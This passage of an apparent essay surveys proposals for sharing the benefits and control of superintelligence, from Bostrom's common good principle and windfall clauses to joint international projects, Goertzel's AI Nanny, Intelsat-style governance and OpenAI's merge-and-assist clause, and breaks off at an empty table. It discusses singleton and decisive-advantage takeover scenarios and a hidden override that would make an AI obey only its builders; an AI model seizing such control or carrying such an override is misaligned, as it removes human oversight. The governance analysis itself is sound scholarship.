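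A ceiling fixed in dollars also becomes too low as the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues consider a future in which world output has grown from $81 trillion in 2017 to about $6 quadrillion. A trillion-dollar profit would then be the same share of the economy as a profit of about $13 billion was in 2017, so the clause would apply to many firms that had done nothing extraordinary. Later work avoids this problem. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) applies the promise to profits that a firm could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* measures profits relative to the global economy.

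Even a firm that pays in full may meet only half of the principle, because it shares the money but still owns the AI, which may serve ideals that few people hold. Bostrom's version for states shows how much power such a clause can leave in one place. If one state's GDP ever exceeded, say, 90% of the world's, it would distribute the excess evenly to everyone. A state with 95% of a $1,000 trillion world economy would give away $50 trillion, or $6,250 per person. It would still have about 90% of world output, and few others could overrule it.

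### The Asilomar version

In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar in California for a conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes breakout sessions where groups discussed which basic principles everyone could agree on. These discussions led to the 23 principles in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories, and their support was roughly the voluntary first step Bostrom had hoped for. In 2018, OpenAI made its own promise of broad benefit.

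The last item on the Asilomar list, headed "Common Good", is almost the same as Bostrom's principle. It adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This doesn't change what the principle requires, since a project that benefits only one state already fails to benefit all humanity, but it shows that the drafters feared a government or company would keep the gains for itself. The phrase restricts only who benefits, so a single government could build and control the world's only superintelligence and still comply, if it shared the benefits and served widely shared ideals.

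The race avoidance principle, that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", is better evidence of how many developers the drafters had in mind. It is written for several teams and doesn't require any of them to merge or drop out. But it covers AI in general, so it doesn't show that the drafters expected several teams to remain independent after one had built superintelligence. Another principle is that the power from controlling highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which society depends. It doesn't limit how much of that power one government or company may have.

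The list also asks for AI to benefit and empower as many people as possible. In the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene defends this with much the same argument about timing as Bostrom's. He argues that some person, company or nation will have the technology first, so people should agree, before they know who that will be, that it is not a private good. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* objects that "sharing" could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs to AI, alongside enormous wealth for others. Bostrom's principle has the same weakness, since it sets no minimum share.

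### The case that the principle assumes a singleton

A demand that superintelligence serve widely shared ideals makes most sense if there will be only one superintelligence. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that such a system might become unstoppably powerful and that its designers would choose its original motivations. In *Superintelligence* he added that if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, its values would determine what happened to all the resources humanity could ever reach. Everyone would then have a stake in those values, whereas the ideals of any one superintelligence would matter much less if there were fifty with roughly equal power.

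Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a single AI acting for everyone. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought things through further and were more like the people they wished to be. As Bostrom explains the proposal, the AI would estimate these improved wishes and act only where it could predict them fairly confidently and they broadly agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer the world towards one.

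Yudkowsky was thinking of a small group of programmers whose AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. If they gave it their own values, they would decide the future for everyone else. Coherent extrapolated volition would spread that influence among all of humanity, so people would have less reason to fight over who builds the AI. Bostrom illustrates this with a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist. Neither would be happy with a compromise under which girls go to school only up to ninth grade. But both might accept Yudkowsky's proposal, because each believes that people who knew more and thought more clearly would agree with him or her.

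Yudkowsky's proposal is very close to the common good principle, because everyone benefits and most people could accept its values. But in his scenario one AI puts those values into practice and nobody else can stop it, so the arrangement starts as a singleton in the narrow sense. It might not remain one, because he wanted the procedure to run once and then replace itself with whatever people's improved wishes called for. Bostrom mentions, as possible replacements, a paternalistic AI, a democratic world government, and a system that gives each person resources and prevents theft and assault in the background. People might also wish for the AI to do nothing, in which case it should shut itself down. Only the shutdown clearly avoids a singleton.

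According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately because his paper had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

In his 2005 note, Bostrom said that a singleton "created ex ante", meaning in advance, could share benefits more equitably than one imposed by a technological winner. This also suggests that he had a single ruler in mind. The common good principle addresses the danger of a winner keeping everything, and it too has to be in place beforehand, so it can be seen as a first step towards the fairer singleton. The idea of a self-enforcing moral code, from the same note, also fits this reading. If everyone adopted and enforced the common good principle, and it were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour, it would itself be a singleton in the broad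 sense.

All this is good evidence that Bostrom often had one dominant AI in mind, but it doesn't show that his principle requires one. The 2005 remark includes no comparison with a lasting balance between independent powers. A vague rule about one technology, with no enforcement, also falls far short of coordinating the whole world's behaviour.

### Several developers could all comply

If three governments built superintelligence at about the same time and none could overrule the other two, all three could still comply with the common good principle. Each would share the gains with everyone on Earth and build its AI to respect ideals that most people hold. They could still disagree about taxes, religion and foreign policy.

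A windfall clause would probably work better without a singleton than under one, since a firm with strong rivals would find it harder to break its promise. Bostrom's version for states even assumes that separate states still exist and that their GDPs can be compared.

Bostrom also recognized that cooperation could prevent a singleton. If AI improves very quickly and developers cooperate little, one project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a singleton. Developers who cooperate could time their progress so that no project gets that far ahead, or could build the AI together without authorizing it to rule.

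Bostrom did not count this as an advantage. He generally wanted more cooperation after superintelligence arrived, to avoid wars, further technology races and competition that pushes incomes down to subsistence. He thought cooperating developers who could shape the outcome might allow a divided world only if they foresaw no catastrophe in it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* takes a more favourable view of division. It argues that deals between major powers to share resources could make the future more pluralistic and morally diverse, which would be an advantage if nobody can be sure which values are right. But it also warns that such deals would need much stronger enforcement than exists now, and that rash ones could do great harm.

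The common good principle does not help with dangers between the three governments. They may still race each other, and each project still carries its own risk of an accident.

### What the later policy paper favours

Bostrom and colleagues develop the same concern for everyone's benefit in more detail in their policy paper, first written in 2016 and revised in 2018. They look for goals that people with very different politics should all care about more if superintelligence is coming, however much they care about those goals now.

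One goal Bostrom and colleagues propose is that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should get some share of the benefit, as compensation for the risk. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear the risk. Another goal, "epsilon-magnanimity", is that people should satisfy a wide range of values once doing so costs almost nothing. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year with 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether such a state gives anything might then matter much more than whether it gives 0.1% or 10%.

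Both goals are compatible with one ruler or with many. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways a future could have epsilon-magnanimity. Many actors with different values could each have some influence, or a single extremely powerful actor could be slightly generous.

They lean towards dispersing power. They warn that wealth and influence could become far more concentrated, even to the point where one nation, organization or person owns and controls everything, and they want to keep concentration from being "unnecessarily large". They also apply the insurance argument to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. But this argument supports individual rights better than it supports independent states, since people could run their own lives under a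 liberal world government.

The strongest evidence that Bostrom and colleagues favour unified control is a goal they call conditional stabilization. They suggest that if only drastic measures can prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination, some actor or actors might need a feasible option to take such measures in time, whether by establishing a singleton, imposing intensive global surveillance, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology or knowledge. Elsewhere they allow the agency that governs the transition to superintelligence to be either centralized or distributed.

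Bostrom and colleagues would therefore reserve unified control for an emergency. But this requires somebody to be strong enough to form a singleton when the emergency comes, and the rest of the world can't be sure that they will wait until then. Bostrom and colleagues do not say whether keeping this option matters more than limiting the concentration of power, so readers could use their list to argue for or against a single ruler, depending on whether they fear war or tyranny more.

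### The five questions

The 2014 principle allows any number of developers to build superintelligence. It excludes nobody by name and sets no penalty for building it for private advantage. Whoever builds the system keeps control, whether that is a company, a government or the kind of joint international project that Bostrom discusses in the same chapter. The principle has no end date, but an organization that adopts it voluntarily can also drop it, at least until a law or treaty makes it binding. The principle is definite only about values, requiring that the technology serve widely shared ideals and benefit everyone.

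The principle was not a plan for a singleton, because it did not specify who would hold control or for how long. Bostrom did think that a single project might well dominate, and in that case the principle would have been a way to make its rule fairer. If several developers had succeeded together, each would have had the same duty to share.

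## Joint international projects

Governments could all follow the common good principle fully and still race each other. Bostrom's more ambitious idea, discussed in chapters 5 and 14 of *Superintelligence*, was that rivals might build the system together. Competing AI teams could pool their work, companies could merge or buy stakes in each other, and states could join in one large project.

*Superintelligence 28* lists the benefits he expected: more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety, and fairer outcomes. Slower progress and more sharing may conflict. Tomasik points out in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, later updated to discuss the book) that rival teams also hide what they learn about making AI more capable. If they pooled that knowledge, superintelligence might arrive sooner. A joint project would be slower only if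 its members chose to spend time on caution, which they could do without being overtaken if nobody was close behind.

### From founding to success

The states first have to agree to join. Bostrom mentions the Human Genome Project, the International Space Station and the particle physics laboratory CERN as precedents, but states formed these collaborations mainly to share costs, and superintelligence would matter far more for national security. A state that expects to succeed alone has little reason to submit its work to joint control, and one that joins may fear that its partners will use the discoveries in secret national programmes.

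His example of mistrust is the Reykjavík summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

Joint projects are easier among allies, but an alliance does not guarantee cooperation. The United States built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help while hiding the work from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally. Later events suggest that a joint project need not leave one power in charge, because people who learn or steal the knowledge can use it elsewhere. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) note that Britain's own test in 1952 reflected its part in the Manhattan Project, and that the Soviet test of 1949 owed much to espionage.

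Bostrom's project would have to prevent this, so it could not work like an open academic collaboration. The members might need to isolate the scientists physically until the work was finished, with a single vetted channel for communicating with the outside world. He thought this level of security might be nearly unattainable at the time, though better lie detection and surveillance could make it feasible later in the century.

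He was less definite about projects outside the joint one. If governments could monitor every serious AI project, and international institutions were strong enough, they might put the promising ones under international control. If not, many countries could still support a joint project and try to finish first. A well-funded project would have a good chance against rivals that had to stay small to avoid detection. The joint project is therefore exclusive in some versions of the plan and only the likely winner in others.

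States that pool their AI projects can gain a decisive lead that none of them would have had alone. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and a lead of more than three months is decisive. Suppose three states would reach human-level AI at two-month intervals, so that the first state's lead over the second is too short. If the first two merge and go no faster than the first would have gone alone, they lead the third by four months, which is enough.

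At the moment of success, the joint project may therefore be able to dominate the world when none of its members could have done so alone. Bostrom gives it no date for dissolving and no procedure for returning power to its members. They would have to choose what to do with the system:

- They could each take a copy home. Several powers would remain, but they could start racing again to improve their copies.
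- They could keep one copy under a council able to overrule any member. That is a singleton in the narrow sense, formed by consent.
- They could shut the system down. All of them would know how to build it again, so somebody would have to stop them.

Only the first choice clearly preserves independent powers, and it gives up much of the safety the states joined to get. Requiring every member to approve each use of the system would stop a majority from ruling the rest, but it would also let one member block the system's use in an emergency. Baruch made the same complaint about the Security Council veto.

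Bostrom describes one restraint on the people inside such a project. If a hundred people controlled it, sixty of them might seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the original rules, even if they would be among the first sixty. But the restraint depends on people having to trust each other. Bostrom points out that it would not apply to an AI that acts as a single agent, so it weakens as the members hand more of the work to the AI system.

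### Why less cooperation may end in more

Bostrom argued that cooperation among developers before superintelligence arrives could reduce cooperation afterwards, although the opposite seems more natural to expect. His argument depends on what would happen by default.

If one project is on course for a decisive advantage, a failure to cooperate makes a singleton more likely. By Bostrom's measure, a race that ends in a singleton ends in a great deal of collaboration, even if one party imposed it on everyone else. If developers cooperate by staying level with each other, several powers remain, and they may later arm against each other.

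If progress is slow and several powers are likely to survive anyway, nothing would cause this reversal. Unlike developers who raced, those who worked together beforehand would have institutions and some trust to build on.

A joint project doesn't fit the reversal well either, since its members cooperate first and may then form a singleton together. "Collaboration" can mean that projects merge or that they keep pace with each other, and these lead to opposite results when one project can pull far ahead. Bostrom's general support for collaboration is therefore weak evidence that he wanted one power in charge, because he left both kinds open.

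### Unification by treaty

Bostrom also did not think a world with many powers would necessarily stay that way. In chapter 11 he considers how a singleton might form after the transition to machine intelligence. One power might pull ahead during a later technological leap, or the powers might unify by treaty.

They would have good reasons to sign a treaty, which could spare them wars, arms races and a scramble for resources in space. States have similar reasons today, but they can't easily verify or enforce compliance, and they quarrel over how to divide the gains.

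Machine intelligence would change each of these problems, though not always for the better. It would improve both surveillance and concealment, and Bostrom did not know which effect would be stronger. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe Carl Shulman's idea of using AI inspectors. States could give an AI inspector unlimited access to their secrets, which they would never give a human inspector, if its builders made it unable to report anything except treaty violations. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that this could help establish a "singleton" regime for enforcing international rules.

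Machine minds might also be able to make more credible commitments than people can. That makes a treaty easier to trust, but it can make bargaining worse. For example, two powers might have 100 between them if they unified, and 40 each if they stayed rivals. Both would gain from any split that gave each more than 40. But if each had already irrevocably committed to refusing less than 60, they could not make a deal.

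Tomasik thought that global unification might be the best hope. He argued that the United States has one government with a monopoly on military development, and that a world government with the same monopoly would make arms races unnecessary. He also warned against relying on unification and wanted arms control that could work among existing states. He quoted the physicist Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 that avoiding a war with advanced nanotechnology would ultimately require a single global security regime. Gubrud thought that nations could create one by mutual agreement while keeping their local laws and customs, and he feared that a world government might become a tyranny.

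Gubrud's arrangement is a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. It is also one in the narrow sense if the signatories can't jointly switch off the machine that enforces their treaty, because they have then agreed to create something that can overrule them all. They are still in charge if they can switch it off.

### Other designs from before 2019

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a dispute over whether states could slow AI down. Some writers had called for regulation to allow more time for safety. Others replied that competing jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds.

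In a later paper, he and Armstrong find that AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that both help and hinder agreement. A state only months behind in an intelligence explosion, where AIs rapidly design better AIs, could be many generations behind in technology. The leader might then safely disarm even nuclear-armed rivals, with far smaller losses than the United States would have suffered to keep its atomic monopoly after 1949. Developing AI might also accidentally cause a catastrophe that threatens the state building it as well as everyone else. Both dangers give states more reason to sign an AI treaty than they had to sign a nuclear one.

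Enforcing it would be harder. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, while Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every participating country. Sanctions might also fail, because a state that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion could withstand them. The worry about inspection now applies less to the largest systems, which need data centres that Katzke and Futerman think would be hard to hide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* nevertheless finds that current proposals for international restrictions face some of the same obstacles as the old plans for controlling atomic energy.

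Shulman and Armstrong had in mind an agreement that would prevent an arms race, allow more careful development and share the benefits among all the powers. States could have kept separate laboratories under common rules instead of joining a single project, which makes the plan closer to arms control than to Bostrom's isolated team.

But Shulman and Armstrong also suggested a way around the enforcement problem. Early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, and those powers could use it to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. A plan for controlled development among equals would then depend on some of them gaining power over the others. They warned that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could become permanent, perhaps as a totalitarian state.

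The AI researcher Ben Goertzel openly proposed a singleton in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He described a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its job would be to prevent dangerous technology while people worked out how to bring about a "Singularity" (his term for runaway technological change) that they would want.

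He argued for it on the grounds that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage with it, and that people will become less able to watch for this themselves. He also thought that a nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably stayed friendly while improving itself. *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, a nanny would not give people more time to solve those problems, because they would have to solve most of them before they could build it safely.

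Goertzel set an unusually specific time limit. The nanny's built-in goals would require it to give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. It would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to governments. If people still didn't know how to proceed when the time ran out, they could restart the nanny for another couple of centuries. The abstract of Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

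He conceded that installing the machine would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would impose it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they do now. He thought both routes were conceivable and expected the second to become easier as leaders came to see the risks. The route affects how fair the start is, but both lead to one machine that can overrule everybody. Its goals would include a strong inhibition against anything a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, which would protect majorities better than minorities.

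Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt also suggested a network of AIs that would police other AIs and stop any of them from suddenly gaining too much power. This comes closer to a lasting balance, although the network's members would have to avoid combining into a single ruler.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a much more ordinary proposal in a July 2017 *New York Times* article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*. He called for an international effort modelled on CERN, with a tightly defined goal such as teaching machines to read. He argued that academic laboratories were too small for the task and that companies had little reason to share what they found. CERN has thousands of scientists and publishes its results, and Marcus hoped a similar AI project would make the technology a public good.

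Bostrom also names CERN as a precedent, but the two plans have little in common apart from international funding. Marcus wanted to publish the results that Bostrom would have kept secret. Any company or state can use an open laboratory's discoveries, so it spreads abilities instead of concentrating them. For the same reason, it would do little against a race in which every extra builder adds risk. Marcus thought the field was making too little progress and was not trying to prevent such a race.

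Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, returned to the danger of an arms race. "MAD" is mutually assured destruction, where two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. They started from the history of powerful technologies that several countries developed, and looked for ways to manage AGI through a treaty and global coordination without making the world less stable. Such a treaty begins with several states and need not end with only one, but it could still become a singleton in the broad sense if it were enforced well enough.

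### Secrecy, software and power

Miles Brundage objected to the secrecy of Bostrom's project in his comment for *Superintelligence 28*. A highly secretive international effort makes sense if a few insights separate human-level AI from superintelligence, because a leak could let a rival catch up or win. It makes less sense if building AI is "a long and incremental slog", because no government could isolate its best scientists for thirty years, and a stolen discovery would be worth less if thousands more were still needed. Slow progress would also make a decisive lead less likely, so a joint project could be more open and would be less likely to rule the world. A finished system might still need guarding, since thieves could take it without doing the years of work.

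A software developer in the same reading group doubted that an international project could produce good software. In his experience, the best programs come from small teams who share an office and have worked together for years. A large collaboration reminded him of the disasters in *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book on why big software projects run late. Brooks's argument rests partly on the number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, which is 45 in a group of ten and 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

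Bostrom replies that broad collaboration does not require many researchers. All of humanity could sponsor the project, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, and employ a single scientist. The developer suggested a similar but more practical plan, in which a core team would write the software in one place while outside teams studied it for flaws. A team that found a bug might win the right to take over the writing. He had read that the company behind the space shuttle's software used a similar adversarial arrangement. The outside teams would also learn how to build AGI themselves, which would help preserve a balance of power and make secrecy harder.

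These answers solve the software problem by reducing the number of people who understand the system, which makes it easier for a few of them to take it over. One participant feared that the first party to gain superintelligence would have to suppress all the others. Another thought the only hope was for the parties to become so entangled early on that none could dominate the others by cheating. Goertzel considered the worry that the nanny's builders would secretly include an override that made it obey only them. He replied that they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. He added that an open, democratic and international process would make a secret override even less likely. His first reply assumes that outsiders could still reach the builders once the machine was running, which is doubtful if the machine obeyed the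 builders.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, praised Bostrom for seeing how important collaboration was, but complained that he did not explain how to persuade companies in a competitive market to invest in each other. Tomasik thought that governments would probably take over AI development before it was finished, and that a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find compromise impossible.

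### Designs with explicit rules

Some later designs specify much more clearly who may build advanced AI and for how long. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a *Multinational AGI Consortium*, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, although work on narrower AI could continue. Like Bostrom's project, the consortium would be highly secure. It would distribute its benefits fairly among the signatories, who would not represent all of humanity unless every country signed.

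The three authors set aside the political feasibility of the moratorium and the detailed rules for enforcing it. *Taking control* (2023) cites both their proposal and polling in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. But people who want slower development may not want one organization to have a monopoly on AI.

A proposal can explicitly tie its end to a condition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction, misuse and geopolitical instability. People would keep access to current, safe applications. Nobody would win the race while the halt lasted. The weak point is deciding when the condition has been met, since a state can always claim that some danger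 remains if it benefits from the halt, or that the danger is over if it expects to win the next race.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in 2025. The paper draws on the international consortium that began building a global satellite communications network in 1964. Under that year's interim agreements, members' votes were based on their investment, and the American member, Comsat, held about 61%. Important decisions also needed support from members with another 12.5%, so Comsat could block these decisions but could not pass them alone.

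The interim agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements tied voting shares to how much each country used the system and capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40%. The leading country thus accepted less control over time, and the strongest member of a joint AI project would need to do the same to keep the project from becoming a means of permanent rule by that member.

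The comparison has a serious gap, because satellites did not make America's partners unnecessary. The partners remained customers, owned the ground stations at their end of each call, and could threaten to build an alternative. If a joint AI project succeeded before the permanent terms were settled, the dominant member might no longer need anyone else's agreement. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the related point that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. A renegotiation date would therefore be much more useful if it fell before the system was powerful enough for its owner to enforce their wishes with it.

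A joint project can also include only allies and compete with everyone else. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson considered what would happen if Western countries combined their efforts. Western developers would stop racing each other, but the race with China might become more intense. A single project might be easier to protect from theft, or it might attract more determined thieves. The clearest effect would be to concentrate power, because a single project would put an enormous amount of control in few hands, while several projects can check each other. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single project.

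### The five questions

The early designs give these answers:

| Design | How many may build? | Who is excluded? | Who controls the result? | How long does it last? | Whose values does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's joint project | One main project, perhaps with small rivals | Outsiders, if states can find and stop them | The members, through a body he leaves undefined | No end date | Everyone's, if the members adopt the common good principle |
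| Shulman and Armstrong's agreement | Possibly several states, under common rules | Violators, though they are hard to detect | The participating powers, or whoever gets early AI | No fixed term | Those of the powers that share the benefits |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | One, with the nanny preventing rivals | Anyone whose technology threatens its work | The nanny | Up to 200 years, with possible renewal | Humanity's, as its builders describe them, with a check for large majorities |
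| Marcus's CERN for AI | Any number | Nobody | Anyone who uses the published results | No fixed term | The public's |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's treaty | Several states could, within agreed limits | Depends on the limits | Depends on the enforcement | No fixed term | Humanity's, with an emphasis on stability |

Only Goertzel aimed at a singleton in the narrow sense, and he wanted it to be temporary. But the successor to his AI nanny would be a more intelligent AI, and the states that gave up control would have no right to get it back.

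Bostrom's joint project might well have produced a singleton if AI improved quickly once it reached human level, because pooling the leaders' efforts makes a decisive lead more likely and nothing in the plan would remove it. If progress was slow, the project could have ended like the Manhattan Project, with its members going home and building their own AI. Shulman and Armstrong's agreement would have left several powers in place as long as ordinary inspection worked. If inspection failed and the leaders enforced the rules with their own early AI, the other states would have depended on the leaders' restraint.

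## OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a suitable rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. People usually call this the merge-and-assist clause. A developer could make this promise alone, whereas a joint project between states has to begin with a negotiation. If every developer made the same promise and kept it, only one project would be left, even though OpenAI's founders had set up the laboratory partly to keep AI out of the hands of a single power.

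### A laboratory to spread AI widely

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

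Altman's plan spread the use of AI much more widely than the control of it. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Even if everyone had an AI assistant, the world would still have one power in charge if those five people could change what all the assistants do.

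OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December. In a draft of the announcement, Altman wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's leading scientist, told the other founders that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He argued that if AI could become very powerful very quickly, and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever.

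In March 2016, Greg Brockman, another founder, made the clearest argument for a world of many powers. While preparing answers for a magazine's fact checker, he wrote that many agents with roughly equal capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", though he wouldn't claim OpenAI had all the answers. A month earlier, Musk had told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was causing him extreme mental stress. Musk thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind, a competitor, might not have accepted that description.

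These emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. Some come from court filings, and OpenAI (2024) published others in its own defence, so each side had a motive for what it released. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to cut off Cursor from AI models after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), a federal jury ruled against Musk because he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict doesn't settle what the founders had promised each other.

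### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money for computers. Sutskever wanted to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Brockman set out three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, with the date left as "when: ??". The next lines of the published email are blacked out, and it is hard to tell whether he meant a national monopoly, an international effort or a bigger source of funds.

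The founders then fell out over who would run the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to "unequivocally" have initial control, though he said this would change quickly. He imagined appointing four members of a board that might grow to sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

Sutskever and Brockman refused in September. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and thought it would be foolish to build a structure that let Musk do the same. Musk had argued that their freedom to quit would restrain him, but they thought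 that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any person who left.

The founders' remedy was a better structure for OpenAI itself. In notes from August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between, recorded their one non-negotiable demand as a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power over the company would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. A sixteen-member board could meet that demand and still rule everyone outside the company. The founders were far more specific about preventing a dictator within the winning project than about preventing the project from dominating the world.

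Brockman came close to the idea of the clause in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to avoid risking the world's destruction in a "down-to-the-wire race" and to take a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this outlook counts as low enmity, because Brockman considered a rival's success far better than a disaster. OpenAI published its Charter about ten weeks later.

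### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says that OpenAI will try to build AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to bring about AGI that benefits everyone. The merge-and-assist clause follows from this. OpenAI was worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

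A project can meet that trigger and still be years from finishing. Suppose it has a steady 30% chance of success each year. Its chance of succeeding within two years is 51%, which meets the trigger, but there is a 24% chance that it will still not have succeeded after four years. In that case, OpenAI would have given up its own attempt for four years while other competitors caught up.

The trigger also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and its nearest rival 55%. OpenAI has no duty to stop, because it doesn't expect the rival to get there first. If the rival has made the same promise but reverses the two estimates, it has no duty to stop either. Both can be sincere and still keep racing. In the 2013 model, a narrow lead forces the leader to cut corners, so the promise is least likely to take effect where it would do the most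 good. An outside body with access to both laboratories might settle who was ahead, but the Charter doesn't provide for one.

The clause also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI would presumably judge this itself, at least at first. "Value-aligned" most obviously means that the rival also wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, much like a developer that follows Bostrom's common good principle. But a company with investors has good reason to find fault with a competitor's values, and the term is vague enough to make that easy. The rival must also agree to the help, since OpenAI planned to work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements".

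It is unclear how much OpenAI would have to give. The word "merge" does not appear in the Charter, but in the draft announcement of OpenAI's for-profit company in March 2019, the founders said they were willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received reduced payouts or none. OpenAI could keep a weaker version of the promise by ceasing to train its own AGI and lending the rival some researchers. It would then still have its own staff and knowledge, and could start competing again if the rival turned reckless, which it couldn't do after a merger.

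### Four laboratories

Suppose OpenAI and three other laboratories, A, B and C, are trying to build AGI, and A meets the clause's trigger condition. If only OpenAI has adopted the clause, it stops competing and assists A, and three independent efforts remain. If all four have adopted it and the others trust A, B and C do the same, and only A's effort remains.

The calculations by Armstrong and colleagues and by Dewey give a rough idea of how much this would help. Suppose A has a capability of 0.9, OpenAI 0.8, B 0.7 and C 0.3, with enmity of 0.5. Separately, suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether or not anyone is racing.

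| Who has adopted the clause | Independent efforts | A's lead | A's safety level in the race | Chance of no catastrophe at 5% per project |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
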